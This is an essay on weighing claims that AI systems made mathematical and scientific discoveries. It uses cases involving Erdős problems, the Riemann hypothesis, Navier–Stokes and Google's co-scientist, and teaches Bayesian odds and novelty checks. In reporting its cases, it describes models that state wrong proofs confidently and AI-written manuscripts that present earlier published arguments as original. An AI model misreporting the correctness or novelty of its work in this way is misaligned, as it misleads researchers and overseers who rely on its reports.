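# Weighing surprising claims of discovery made by AI systems

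## Kinds of discovery claim and the arithmetic of belief

A discovery claim states that an AI system has found something true, useful and not known before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the model had found solutions already in print and that the post soon disappeared. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann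 Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics.

The 2025 announcement was wrong and the 2026 one was right, so a reader who either believed or dismissed every such announcement would have made a mistake. Surface features would not have helped much in telling the two apart, because both announcements came from employees of the company that built the model and concerned problems famous enough to make news.

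A claim can also fail one part of the definition and meet the others. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333, presenting it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had settled by itself. The claim failed on novelty because Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper, which another user pointed out within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Many claims failed on truth in First Proof, a challenge of early 2026 in which eleven mathematicians set ten problems whose proofs they had not yet published. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the AI-written proofs in circulation and found them largely bogus, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported. On usefulness, Andrew Sutherland of MIT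 said in the same article that the solution of a typical Erdős problem need not have wider implications.

### Who is speaking

Most readers learn of a discovery claim secondhand or thirdhand. The AI system reports on its own work, the developer announces it, and the press repeats the announcement. An episode from August 2026 involved all three. A member of Anthropic's staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Claude failed, but an unreleased research version of the model improved on a longstanding lower bound for the share of those zeros that obey the hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

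Claude recommended in its report that a human number theorist validate the findings. Before publishing, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians examine the work, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude. The company's post said plainly that the hypothesis itself remained open. Even so, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had to begin by telling readers that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

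These speakers know different things and go wrong in different ways. A model can easily report a discovery, and its tone is little guide to whether the report is true. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American that a model will come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and will "sound confident about it." A developer can see things outsiders cannot, most importantly how many problems the system tried and failed to solve, but it also benefits from good news. Quanta Magazine calls the solved Erdős problems, in effect, a series of publicity coups for the technology companies.

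Sometimes a user of an AI system, rather than its developer, announces a discovery. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, was surprised that until May 2026 most of the new AI results on it came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. One of them, Liam Price, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains and depends on others to do it. Bloom also sees 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked but no human has read. A person's name is on the announcement of such a paper, but the only assurance that it is correct comes from the system.

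The press seldom checks the mathematics, and it errs in both directions. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own, but the mathematicians who ran the searches say that the model pointed them to references. In *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Forshaw (2026) still called Alpöge's result a "claim" nearly two weeks after the Lean community had certified it.

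### What a check looks like

The object of a claim matters as much as the speaker, because it determines what an outsider can do to test it.

A theorem comes with a proof, a finite chain of steps that each follow from axioms or earlier steps. A person or a program can check every step, without relying on sampling or measurement. When Barreto and Price obtained a solution to Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026, Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to certify that the logic held. Even after a complete check, people still have to determine whether the checked statement is the one everybody has in mind and whether somebody had already proved it.

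A new material usually starts as a calculation in which the system proposes an arrangement of atoms and predicts that it will be stable, perhaps with some valuable property. A laboratory then has to make the substance and measure it to test the prediction. Synthesis can fail for reasons unrelated to the prediction, and measurements such as X-ray patterns need interpretation, so competent chemists can disagree about what is in the sample. This check takes much longer than running a proof checker, and it yields only a degree of support.

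A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not intend. Its finder can demonstrate it by giving the running program a particular input and showing the result, such as leaked data or the execution of a command the program should have refused. A demonstration on the real program, in a version people use, proves that the flaw exists there, but it does not show how easily an attacker could reach the flaw in an ordinary installation or how much damage would follow. A failed demonstration is less conclusive, since the flaw may be hard to trigger.

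So withholding evidence means different things in different fields. If a company announces a theorem but withholds the proof, readers may fairly count that against the claim, because the company could easily show it. But a company that withholds the details of a vulnerability may be waiting for the software's maintainers to repair it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Speakers and checks both supply evidence, and a standard way to calculate how far evidence should move a belief is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, which means it has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing.

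Three quantities enter the rule. The *prior odds* are how likely the claim is to be true against false before anyone counts the evidence in question. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The *posterior odds* are the odds once the evidence is in:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

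P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the announcement, which nobody knows. The right side is then the prior odds, P(H) / P(not-H), times the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

In an example with invented numbers, a claim has prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. Counting cases shows why the probability is still low. If 100 of 10,000 such claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones, then it accompanies 80 true claims and 396 false ones, and 80 out of 476 is again about 17%. The evidence was good and raised the probability about seventeenfold, but false claims were so common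 to begin with that they still outnumber the true ones among claims with this evidence. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 99, and reaching a probability of 95% would take a ratio of 1,881.

The same thing happens with medical and drug tests. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 23% chance of being a user. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 10%, or 9.5, and it is this low mainly because 10% of non-users test positive. For a check on a discovery claim, the equivalent of that 10% is the *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong results that the check passes. Even if a check passes every correct result, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by at most one divided by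 the false-pass rate.

A model's confidence is weak evidence by this measure. Williams's remark can be read to mean that a model produces a confident proof nine times in ten even when it cannot solve the problem. If so, the likelihood ratio of a confident proof is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and seeing one would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 1.1% at most.

When evidence arrives in stages, the reader can multiply the odds by each new likelihood ratio, provided that the ratio takes account of the evidence the reader already has. Suppose, again for illustration, that the claim now at odds of 20 to 99 passes a second, separate check with a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds become 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. Ten newspaper stories that all rest on the developer's post would together add almost nothing. Once the post is public, the stories are about as likely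 to appear whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio near 1.

The odds form also helps to identify the source of a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who start from different probabilities can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, which leaves only their starting probabilities in dispute. In an invented example, one reader has prior odds of 1 to 99 and another has 1 to 9. After evidence with a ratio of 20, they reach 17% and 69%. After a check with a ratio of 10,000, both are at 99% or above. When a very strong check is available, as it often is for theorems, the prior is hardly worth arguing about for long. But for a material that no laboratory has yet made, the prior may be most of what readers have to go on.

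A fair objection to this arithmetic is that the numbers are seldom known. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, raises it against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who illustrated improbable events by drawing balls from an urn. Deming replies that in the empirical sciences nobody knows what is in the urn. That is right, and a prior of 1% for an AI company's next announcement is not a measurement. But a reader who declines to pick a number still has some view about how often such claims turn out to be true, and the arithmetic makes that view explicit enough for others to correct. A rough range is often sufficient.

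### Two senses of "surprising"

People call a claim surprising when it is improbable given what they already knew, or when it would be important if true. Only the improbability should affect the prior odds. For example, Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* argues that whether it is extraordinary to claim that added carbon dioxide will heat the Earth depends on how well the claim fits known physics, not on how grave the consequences would be.

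Importance and improbability can easily occur separately in AI results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 statement about points in the plane. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so the result was both important and improbable given what they knew. A solution to an obscure Erdős problem is not important, and it is no longer improbable now that AI systems have produced so many. The Riemann hypothesis was clearly important, and most mathematicians already expected it to be true, so the improbable part was that anyone had a proof.

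Some evidence on this difference comes from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published studies and got a statistically significant result in 36% of the repeats. Effects rated more surprising held up less often by that measure (a correlation of −0.244). The correlation was −0.105 for an effect's importance, judged partly by citations, and the researchers saw little evidence that importance mattered. Both correlations are weak, chance could account for part of the gap between them, and psychology experiments are very different from proofs. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if improbability lowers the odds that a claim holds up and importance by itself does not.

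Deming would call a claim "extraordinary" only if a massive body of existing evidence contradicts it, not if it is merely novel. This is a sound warning against dismissing new ideas by reflex, but it is too narrow for setting odds. A claim can deserve a low prior because most earlier claims like it failed, even if nothing contradicts it directly. Priors also need updating as the track record changes. Early in 2026 Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math"; the unit distance result came a few months later, and a prior set that winter would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

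A claim's importance affects its probability indirectly, because famous problems attract more false announcements and give announcers more to gain. A reader should count that effect once, either in the record of similar claims or in the likelihood ratio, and not add a further penalty because the claim sounds momentous. Importance matters mainly at the end, when the reader decides how much checking to do and considers how much harm a mistake would cause.

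A reader judging a claim therefore starts by stating it exactly, since nobody can give odds to a statement that keeps changing. The reader then takes a starting probability from the record of similar claims. Next, the reader weighs the announcement as testimony and asks how it could have arisen if the claim were false, which determines the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Finally, the reader applies the checks that suit a theorem, a material or a vulnerability, and then decides whether the evidence is enough to act on.

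## Working out what is being claimed

An announcement that an AI system has made a discovery usually contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. For instance, the result may be correct but already known, or new but mostly the work of people. It helps to split the announcement into five parts and ask a different question about each.

| Part of the claim | Question to ask | Where to look |
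|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | What exactly did the system establish, and is that what people take the claim to mean? | The proof, sample or demonstration |
| The result is new | Had anyone already published the result or its main idea? | Earlier literature and specialists |
| The result matters | What can specialists now do or conclude that they could not before? | Specialists outside the company |
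| The AI did it | Which ideas came from the system, and which from people or earlier papers? | Prompts, outputs and transcripts |
| People helped only as much as stated | Who chose the problem, wrote the prompts, selected among the outputs and repaired mistakes? | The developer's records |

Checking one part of a claim seldom settles another. For example, a proof can pass a check in Lean and still not be new. The whole claim is also less likely to be true than any single part. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five parts independently has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

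An answer can be technically correct without addressing the intended question. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 63 of its answers were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

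The extent of human help can be just as hard to determine. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that, for the First Proof challenge, Google DeepMind pasted the ten problem statements into Aletheia unaltered and used a fixed prompt to filter the outputs. OpenAI offered solutions to six of the problems, and experts regard five of them as correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model, but it did not disclose how. Outsiders therefore can't tell what OpenAI's model did alone, as they roughly can for Aletheia.

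### The Erdős episode of October 2025, step by step

The false announcement about ten Erdős problems grew out of an accurate one about a literature search. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American. On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago," eWeek reports. This post was accurate, since Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks and told readers that the solution was old.

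Sawhney then joined Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, and they gave the model the other open problems. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. This was also true, but readers had to know how Bloom's website worked to understand what "listed as open" meant.

Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. One website listed the problems as open, but his post claimed that no one in mathematics had solved them. The Decoder faults the phrase "found solutions", which can mean finding a paper or working out a proof. That phrase was true in the first sense. The words "previously unsolved" made the post false and also kept readers from taking "found" in the right sense.

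Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation." He lists a problem as open on his website if he personally has not seen a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

The results' correctness was never in question, because human mathematicians had proved and published them years before. The AI did less than Weil's post suggested but more than a search engine could. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes what it did. The solution to Problem 1043 appeared in an aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the aside, then translated and explained the German proofs. For Problem 750, it found a theorem about a slightly different question and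 noticed the short extra step that turned it into partial progress on Erdős's question. It also contributed a new idea on Problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's website to solve the problem. An announcement of only that result, crediting the commenters, would have been true.

The episode is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches but in at least two cases with an original proof. According to Quanta Magazine, a Google DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture came the same month, and in August the company settled three more of Erdős's problems. Noga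 Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of them, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can do it. But each new solution still needs to be checked for novelty.

### Correct theorems with borrowed ideas

The three Erdős problems solved in August were part of a larger announcement. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. They included a better upper bound on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a group is sofic if simpler, finite structures can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic.

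OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts with Lean proofs of all ten results, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) noted that the Lean files left no step unproven. The mathematics held up, and the objections that followed were about novelty and credit.

OpenAI's first press release said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade." Specialists who read the manuscripts found that two of the proofs drew on earlier papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, which the manuscript presented as original. The main step of the soficity proof combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas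 Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

OpenAI's sentence is perhaps true of soficity if read narrowly. Nobody had produced a non-sofic group before Astra, so one could say there had been no progress on the "main result". But most readers would take the sentence to mean that the field had been stuck, and Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argues that the two earlier papers show it was not. He also thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit the earlier ideas in the paper, and he blames the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

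Miller makes the more serious charge that OpenAI effectively plagiarized his work, and he says the pattern "points to research misconduct." The missing citation is a fault, but by itself it does not show that anyone left it out on purpose, because a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without naming the source. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper and has replaced the sentence about the lost decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* now describes each result as resolving or substantially advancing "a long-standing open problem."

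If a claim of novelty is wrong, the claim about what the AI did may be wrong too. OpenAI says in its post that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, "while the mathematical arguments themselves were generated by our system." It adds that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. That principle seems right. But if the central argument of the sphere-packing proof was already in Miller's paper, the system did not originate all of the mathematics, no matter how little OpenAI's staff helped.

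The cost of the results also needs to be stated exactly. According to OpenAI's post, the tokens needed for the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), writing on the day of the announcement, understood the figure as less than $2,000 for each problem, which could make the total ten times as high. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

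### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes

Five weeks later, a much larger result led to a more bitter dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced closely related results covering the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. He had obtained them with Levent Alpöge and several AI models, including OpenAI's.

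Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have gained access to this work and benefited from it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He says that Bubeck denied this but would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, Scientific American reports. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a rumor about the pair's work prompted the company's effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. The company recognizes the pair's priority on the version of the Euler problem with an external force. It says that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial that called any such influence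 "impossible." Bubeck has also denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit, and he apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

The public evidence does not settle what the model learned from whom. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that mathematicians now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. A time-stamp can show when a team had a complete proof, but not where its ideas came from. Nobody seems to dispute that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

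Experts may also disagree about what OpenAI solved. In its proof, a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the prize problem allows. Many experts had imagined the problem without such a force, according to Scientific American, and some may feel that OpenAI used a loophole.

### A hypothesis that was already in pieces

Separating the parts is just as useful outside mathematics. Early in 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave a short prompt to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. The prompt asked how some drug-resistant bacteria acquire the genes that make them dangerous, a problem his team had worked on for a decade. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the tool had "solved" the problem in two days. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked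 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* also compared the tool's two days with the team's ten years.

In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that his team deliberately tested the system on questions the team had already explored in its own experiments. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a question that had taken years to resolve by experiment and whose answer was still unpublished. This was a good design for testing correctness, because the team already knew the answer and the system could not simply look it up.

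The superbug problem that Google's AI co-scientist reportedly solved in two days was a weaker test of novelty than it first seemed. The system's answer was that certain mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria, spread by picking up tails from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quotes New Scientist's reporting that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the research team, which already described how the elements take tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. So the system may have reached the right answer partly because it overlooked a limitation that had held the researchers back. Penadés,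 one of the researchers, told New Scientist that everything had been published in separate pieces and the system had managed to put them together.

Comparing two days with ten years is also misleading because the ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis to be true, while the system produced only the hypothesis. An accurate claim would be that the co-scientist combined published findings into a hypothesis that matched unpublished experiments. This is still impressive and would be useful to a laboratory deciding what to test first.

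### How to check for novelty

In all these cases, people learned about the earlier work after the announcement, or the press left it out. The cases suggest doing a novelty check, which is a search, ideally before the announcement, for earlier work that already contains the result or its main idea.

1. Write down the result and the main idea separately, each in its most general form. The paper that solved Erdős Problem 515 proves something broader in different vocabulary, and it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
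2. Ask several AI models, in fresh sessions, to find a solution or partial progress. Tell them to look even if a list calls the problem open, as Sawhney and Sellke did.
3. Look in places that a database search may miss, such as competition problems, personal websites, papers in other languages and passing remarks. Problem 397 turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team.
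4. Read whatever turns up, and compare definitions. For Problem 515, the old theorem applies only if the paper's definition of a "subharmonic" function allows certain singularities, and it took a careful reading to confirm this.
5. Examine the AI system's transcript to learn whether it had read the earlier work.
6. Send the result to specialists and ask them specifically about earlier work, since they may otherwise check only the proof.
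7. Publish the search along with the result, including its date and the models used, so that others can extend it.

The second step is quick, and it might have prevented an embarrassment that Bubeck and colleagues describe. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about an unpublished question in coding theory. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Alon had published the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When they put the question to GPT-5 Pro afresh, it named Alon's paper. By then they knew what to look for, so an earlier search might not have found the paper, but it would have taken only a few minutes.

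The fifth step has a limit, because a clean transcript rules out only one route by which earlier work could have reached the system. The Google DeepMind team scanned Aletheia's logs and concluded that the system had not copied several old solutions directly, but the team could not exclude that Aletheia had absorbed them in training, a risk it calls "subconscious plagiarism."

Claims about materials need a similar search, since a predicted compound may duplicate one that a database already lists.

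### What "no earlier work found" is worth

After Sawhney and Sellke showed what GPT-5 could find, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting reports of failed searches on the Erdős website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. Its strength depends on the search's false-pass rate, which is how often the search would miss a published solution. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the result is new by about one divided by that rate.

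Suppose that half of all AI solutions to obscure open problems are already in print, and that a search misses 20% of existing solutions. A search that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability that the result is new from 50% to 83%. If a specialist who would catch half of what the search missed also finds nothing, the odds double to 10 to 1, or 91%. Repeating the first search with the same model and wording would add much less, because it would tend to miss the same papers.

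The Google DeepMind study suggests that real searches can do worse than this. Aletheia correctly solved 13 problems as Erdős intended them. The team initially counted nine of these solutions as new, but only five by the time it published the study, partly because outside experts had seen the solutions. In its March 2026 overview paper, the team counted four. So more than half of the solutions that careful mathematicians had once considered new were already in the literature. The team found that checking for earlier solutions was the longest and hardest step, harder than checking the proofs, and it describes its classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty."

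These problems were obscure, however, which makes an old solution easy to miss. The team explains that many of the solutions were so simple that they would not have attracted attention if a human had found them. In the team's experience, human mathematicians very rarely repeat known results in this way. But nobody needs a long search to be confident that the Riemann hypothesis had no forgotten proof. For a famous problem, the search should concentrate on the main idea, which is where OpenAI's August announcement went wrong.

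New results often rely on borrowed ideas. Kevin Barreto, who helped to obtain AI solutions to Problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. A claim of a new method therefore needs its own evidence. The solutions still have value, since human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

### Grading autonomy and significance

The remaining parts of a claim, how important the result is and how much of it the AI did, are matters of degree. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues propose grading the two separately. A letter describes the AI's autonomy. H means that people did the core mathematics and the AI's contribution was minor, C means that people and AI both contributed something essential, and A means that the AI generated the core content without essential human intervention. A number from 0 to 4 describes the result's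 significance, regardless of how it came about.

| Level | Criterion | Google DeepMind's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős Problems 652, 654 and 1040 (A0) |
| 1 | New, but below the standard of a research paper | Erdős Problem 1051 (A1) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal | A paper on "eigenweights" (A2), one on independent sets (C2) and one on decision processes (H2) |
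| 3 | A major advance, of the kind found in the top five general journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Assigning the letter requires a record of who did what. Google DeepMind suggests publishing a "human-AI interaction card", a short log of the main exchanges with a link to the full prompts and outputs. According to the card for the paper on independent sets, two mathematicians first asked for a proof of an inequality, and Google's model Gemini Deep Think gave a correct one. They then asked about a harder extension. Aletheia gave an outline with the crucial ideas, and the mathematicians worked out the details with new and simpler proofs. The mathematicians and the AI were both essential, so the paper gets a C. In the eigenweights paper, a human posed three versions of a question about certain constants in arithmetic geometry, and Aletheia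 fully answered each one, so the paper gets an A. A paper can therefore get an A even if a human chose the problem and wrote the paper. If talking to an AI system only inspires a mathematician's idea, the grade is H.

Assigning the number requires judgment by specialists in the area, and Google DeepMind graded its own work here. Level 2 is also very broad, covering the great majority of papers by professional mathematicians. The team warns that an A2 result does not mean AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

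In March 2026 the team knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. In May the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the five top journals, "without any hesitation." That suggests a grade of 3, though it is one expert's quick opinion. Weil's ten Erdős problems would receive no grade because Google DeepMind excludes solutions that were already in the literature.

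*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes another scale, which covers science more broadly. Its six levels of autonomy run from 0, where the AI only carries out requested calculations or searches, to 5. At level 3, the system chooses and runs experiments itself on a question that people have set. The co-scientist falls below that level because it proposed a hypothesis and people had done the experiments. The paper also recommends a separate report on reliability (how often the system errs and how badly), which Google DeepMind's two scales do not cover.

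A single letter can leave out much of how the Navier–Stokes proof came about. OpenAI's agents produced the mathematics, which suggests an A. But OpenAI's staff moved agents to this problem once the Euler result made it look promising, gave them that result to work from, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful insights between groups. Someone who considers this steering essential would choose C. Neither letter would show that the proof draws on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because the scale measures only what people contributed during the project.

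## Choosing a starting probability

Once a claim has an exact wording, a reader can ask how often similar earlier claims turned out to be true. Those earlier claims form a *reference class*, and the share that were true is its *base rate*. But any claim belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ greatly.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) points out that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Maier argues against dismissing the note on that record alone, because Alpöge is a serious number theorist and released the proof as Lean code.

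### Four classes for one announcement

Before anyone had run the code, a reader of the note could have classed the claim by its problem, its source, the AI system or the kind of evidence. The table uses invented records to show how much this choice matters. To turn a record into a probability, I add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so r true claims out of n give (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it keeps a short or one-sided record from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

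| Class drawn by | Earlier claims in the class | Invented record | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis | 0 of 998 true | 0.1% |
| Source | The same laboratory's announcements in mathematics | 7 of 8 true | 80% |
| System | Major results credited to the same family of models | 5 of 8 true | 60% |
| Evidence | Claims released with a complete Lean proof | 18 of 18 true | 95% |

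Each class leaves something out. Most people who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis had no Lean proof, so their claims resemble Alpöge's mainly in subject. Their record does show that the problem is very hard and that attempts at it often contain mistakes. The laboratory's earlier announcements mostly concerned easier problems. The class based on evidence is the most relevant to whether a theorem is true, but most of the proofs in it were far shorter than Alpöge's archive, which has about 17 million lines.

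The reliability of AI-written proofs can depend heavily on their source, even when the problems are the same. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten problems of the First Proof challenge. Five of its six solutions held up, whereas many of the AI-written proofs then in circulation did not. A single base rate for all AI proofs of First Proof problems would have been too low for OpenAI's solutions and too high for the rest.

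One response is to narrow the class until everything in it closely resembles the claim, but this leaves few members. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was almost the only member of the class of Millennium Prize Problems that an AI company's staff had announced as solved with a complete Lean proof. After one success in one case, Laplace's rule gives only a 67% probability that the next case will succeed.

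### Combining the classes

The plain average of the four priors in the table is 59%, but averaging gives the long list of failed amateurs the same say as the Lean code. It is better to start from one broad class and treat the other features of the claim as evidence, using the odds form of Bayes' rule. Here is how that could go, again with invented numbers:

1. The record of the problem gives prior odds of 1 to 999.
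2. Suppose that 40% of correct proofs, but only 0.5% of wrong ones, would come from a professional number theorist at a laboratory with a good record. The likelihood ratio is 80, and the odds become 80 to 999, or about 7%.
3. Among claims from such people, suppose that half of the correct ones and one in 200 of the wrong ones come with an apparently complete Lean proof. The ratio is 100, and the odds become 8,000 to 999, or 89%.
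4. The model's own record adds little, because the laboratory's record consists largely of the same results. With a ratio of 1.5, the odds become 12,000 to 999, or 92%.

In the last step, a reader who looked at the model's record on its own might have chosen a ratio of 20 and ended with a probability above 99%, but that would count the same successes twice.

The ratios are guesses, so it helps to try others. If the second and third steps each have a ratio of only 20, and the last step is left out, the result is 29%. Even a range as wide as 29% to 92% is enough to justify taking the note seriously and waiting for somebody to run the code.

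For the same reason, a reader who has already counted the release of the Lean code as evidence should count a successful run of the checker only for what it adds to that evidence. It may be simpler to stop after the second step, at 7%, and leave the Lean code for the checking stage.

### Attempts, answers and announcements

Real base rates depend heavily on what one counts as a case. The best measurement for early 2026 comes from Google DeepMind's run of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. After Aletheia had screened its own work, 212 candidate answers remained, and human mathematicians graded 200 of them. Feng and colleagues report that 137 of these were flawed. The same study supports four different rates:

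| What one wants to know | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Was a graded answer technically correct? | 63 of 200 | 31.5% |
| Did it answer the intended question? | 13 of 200 | 6.5% |
| Did it do so and still count as new in March 2026? | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Did a problem on the list yield a new solution? | 4 of 700 | 0.6% |

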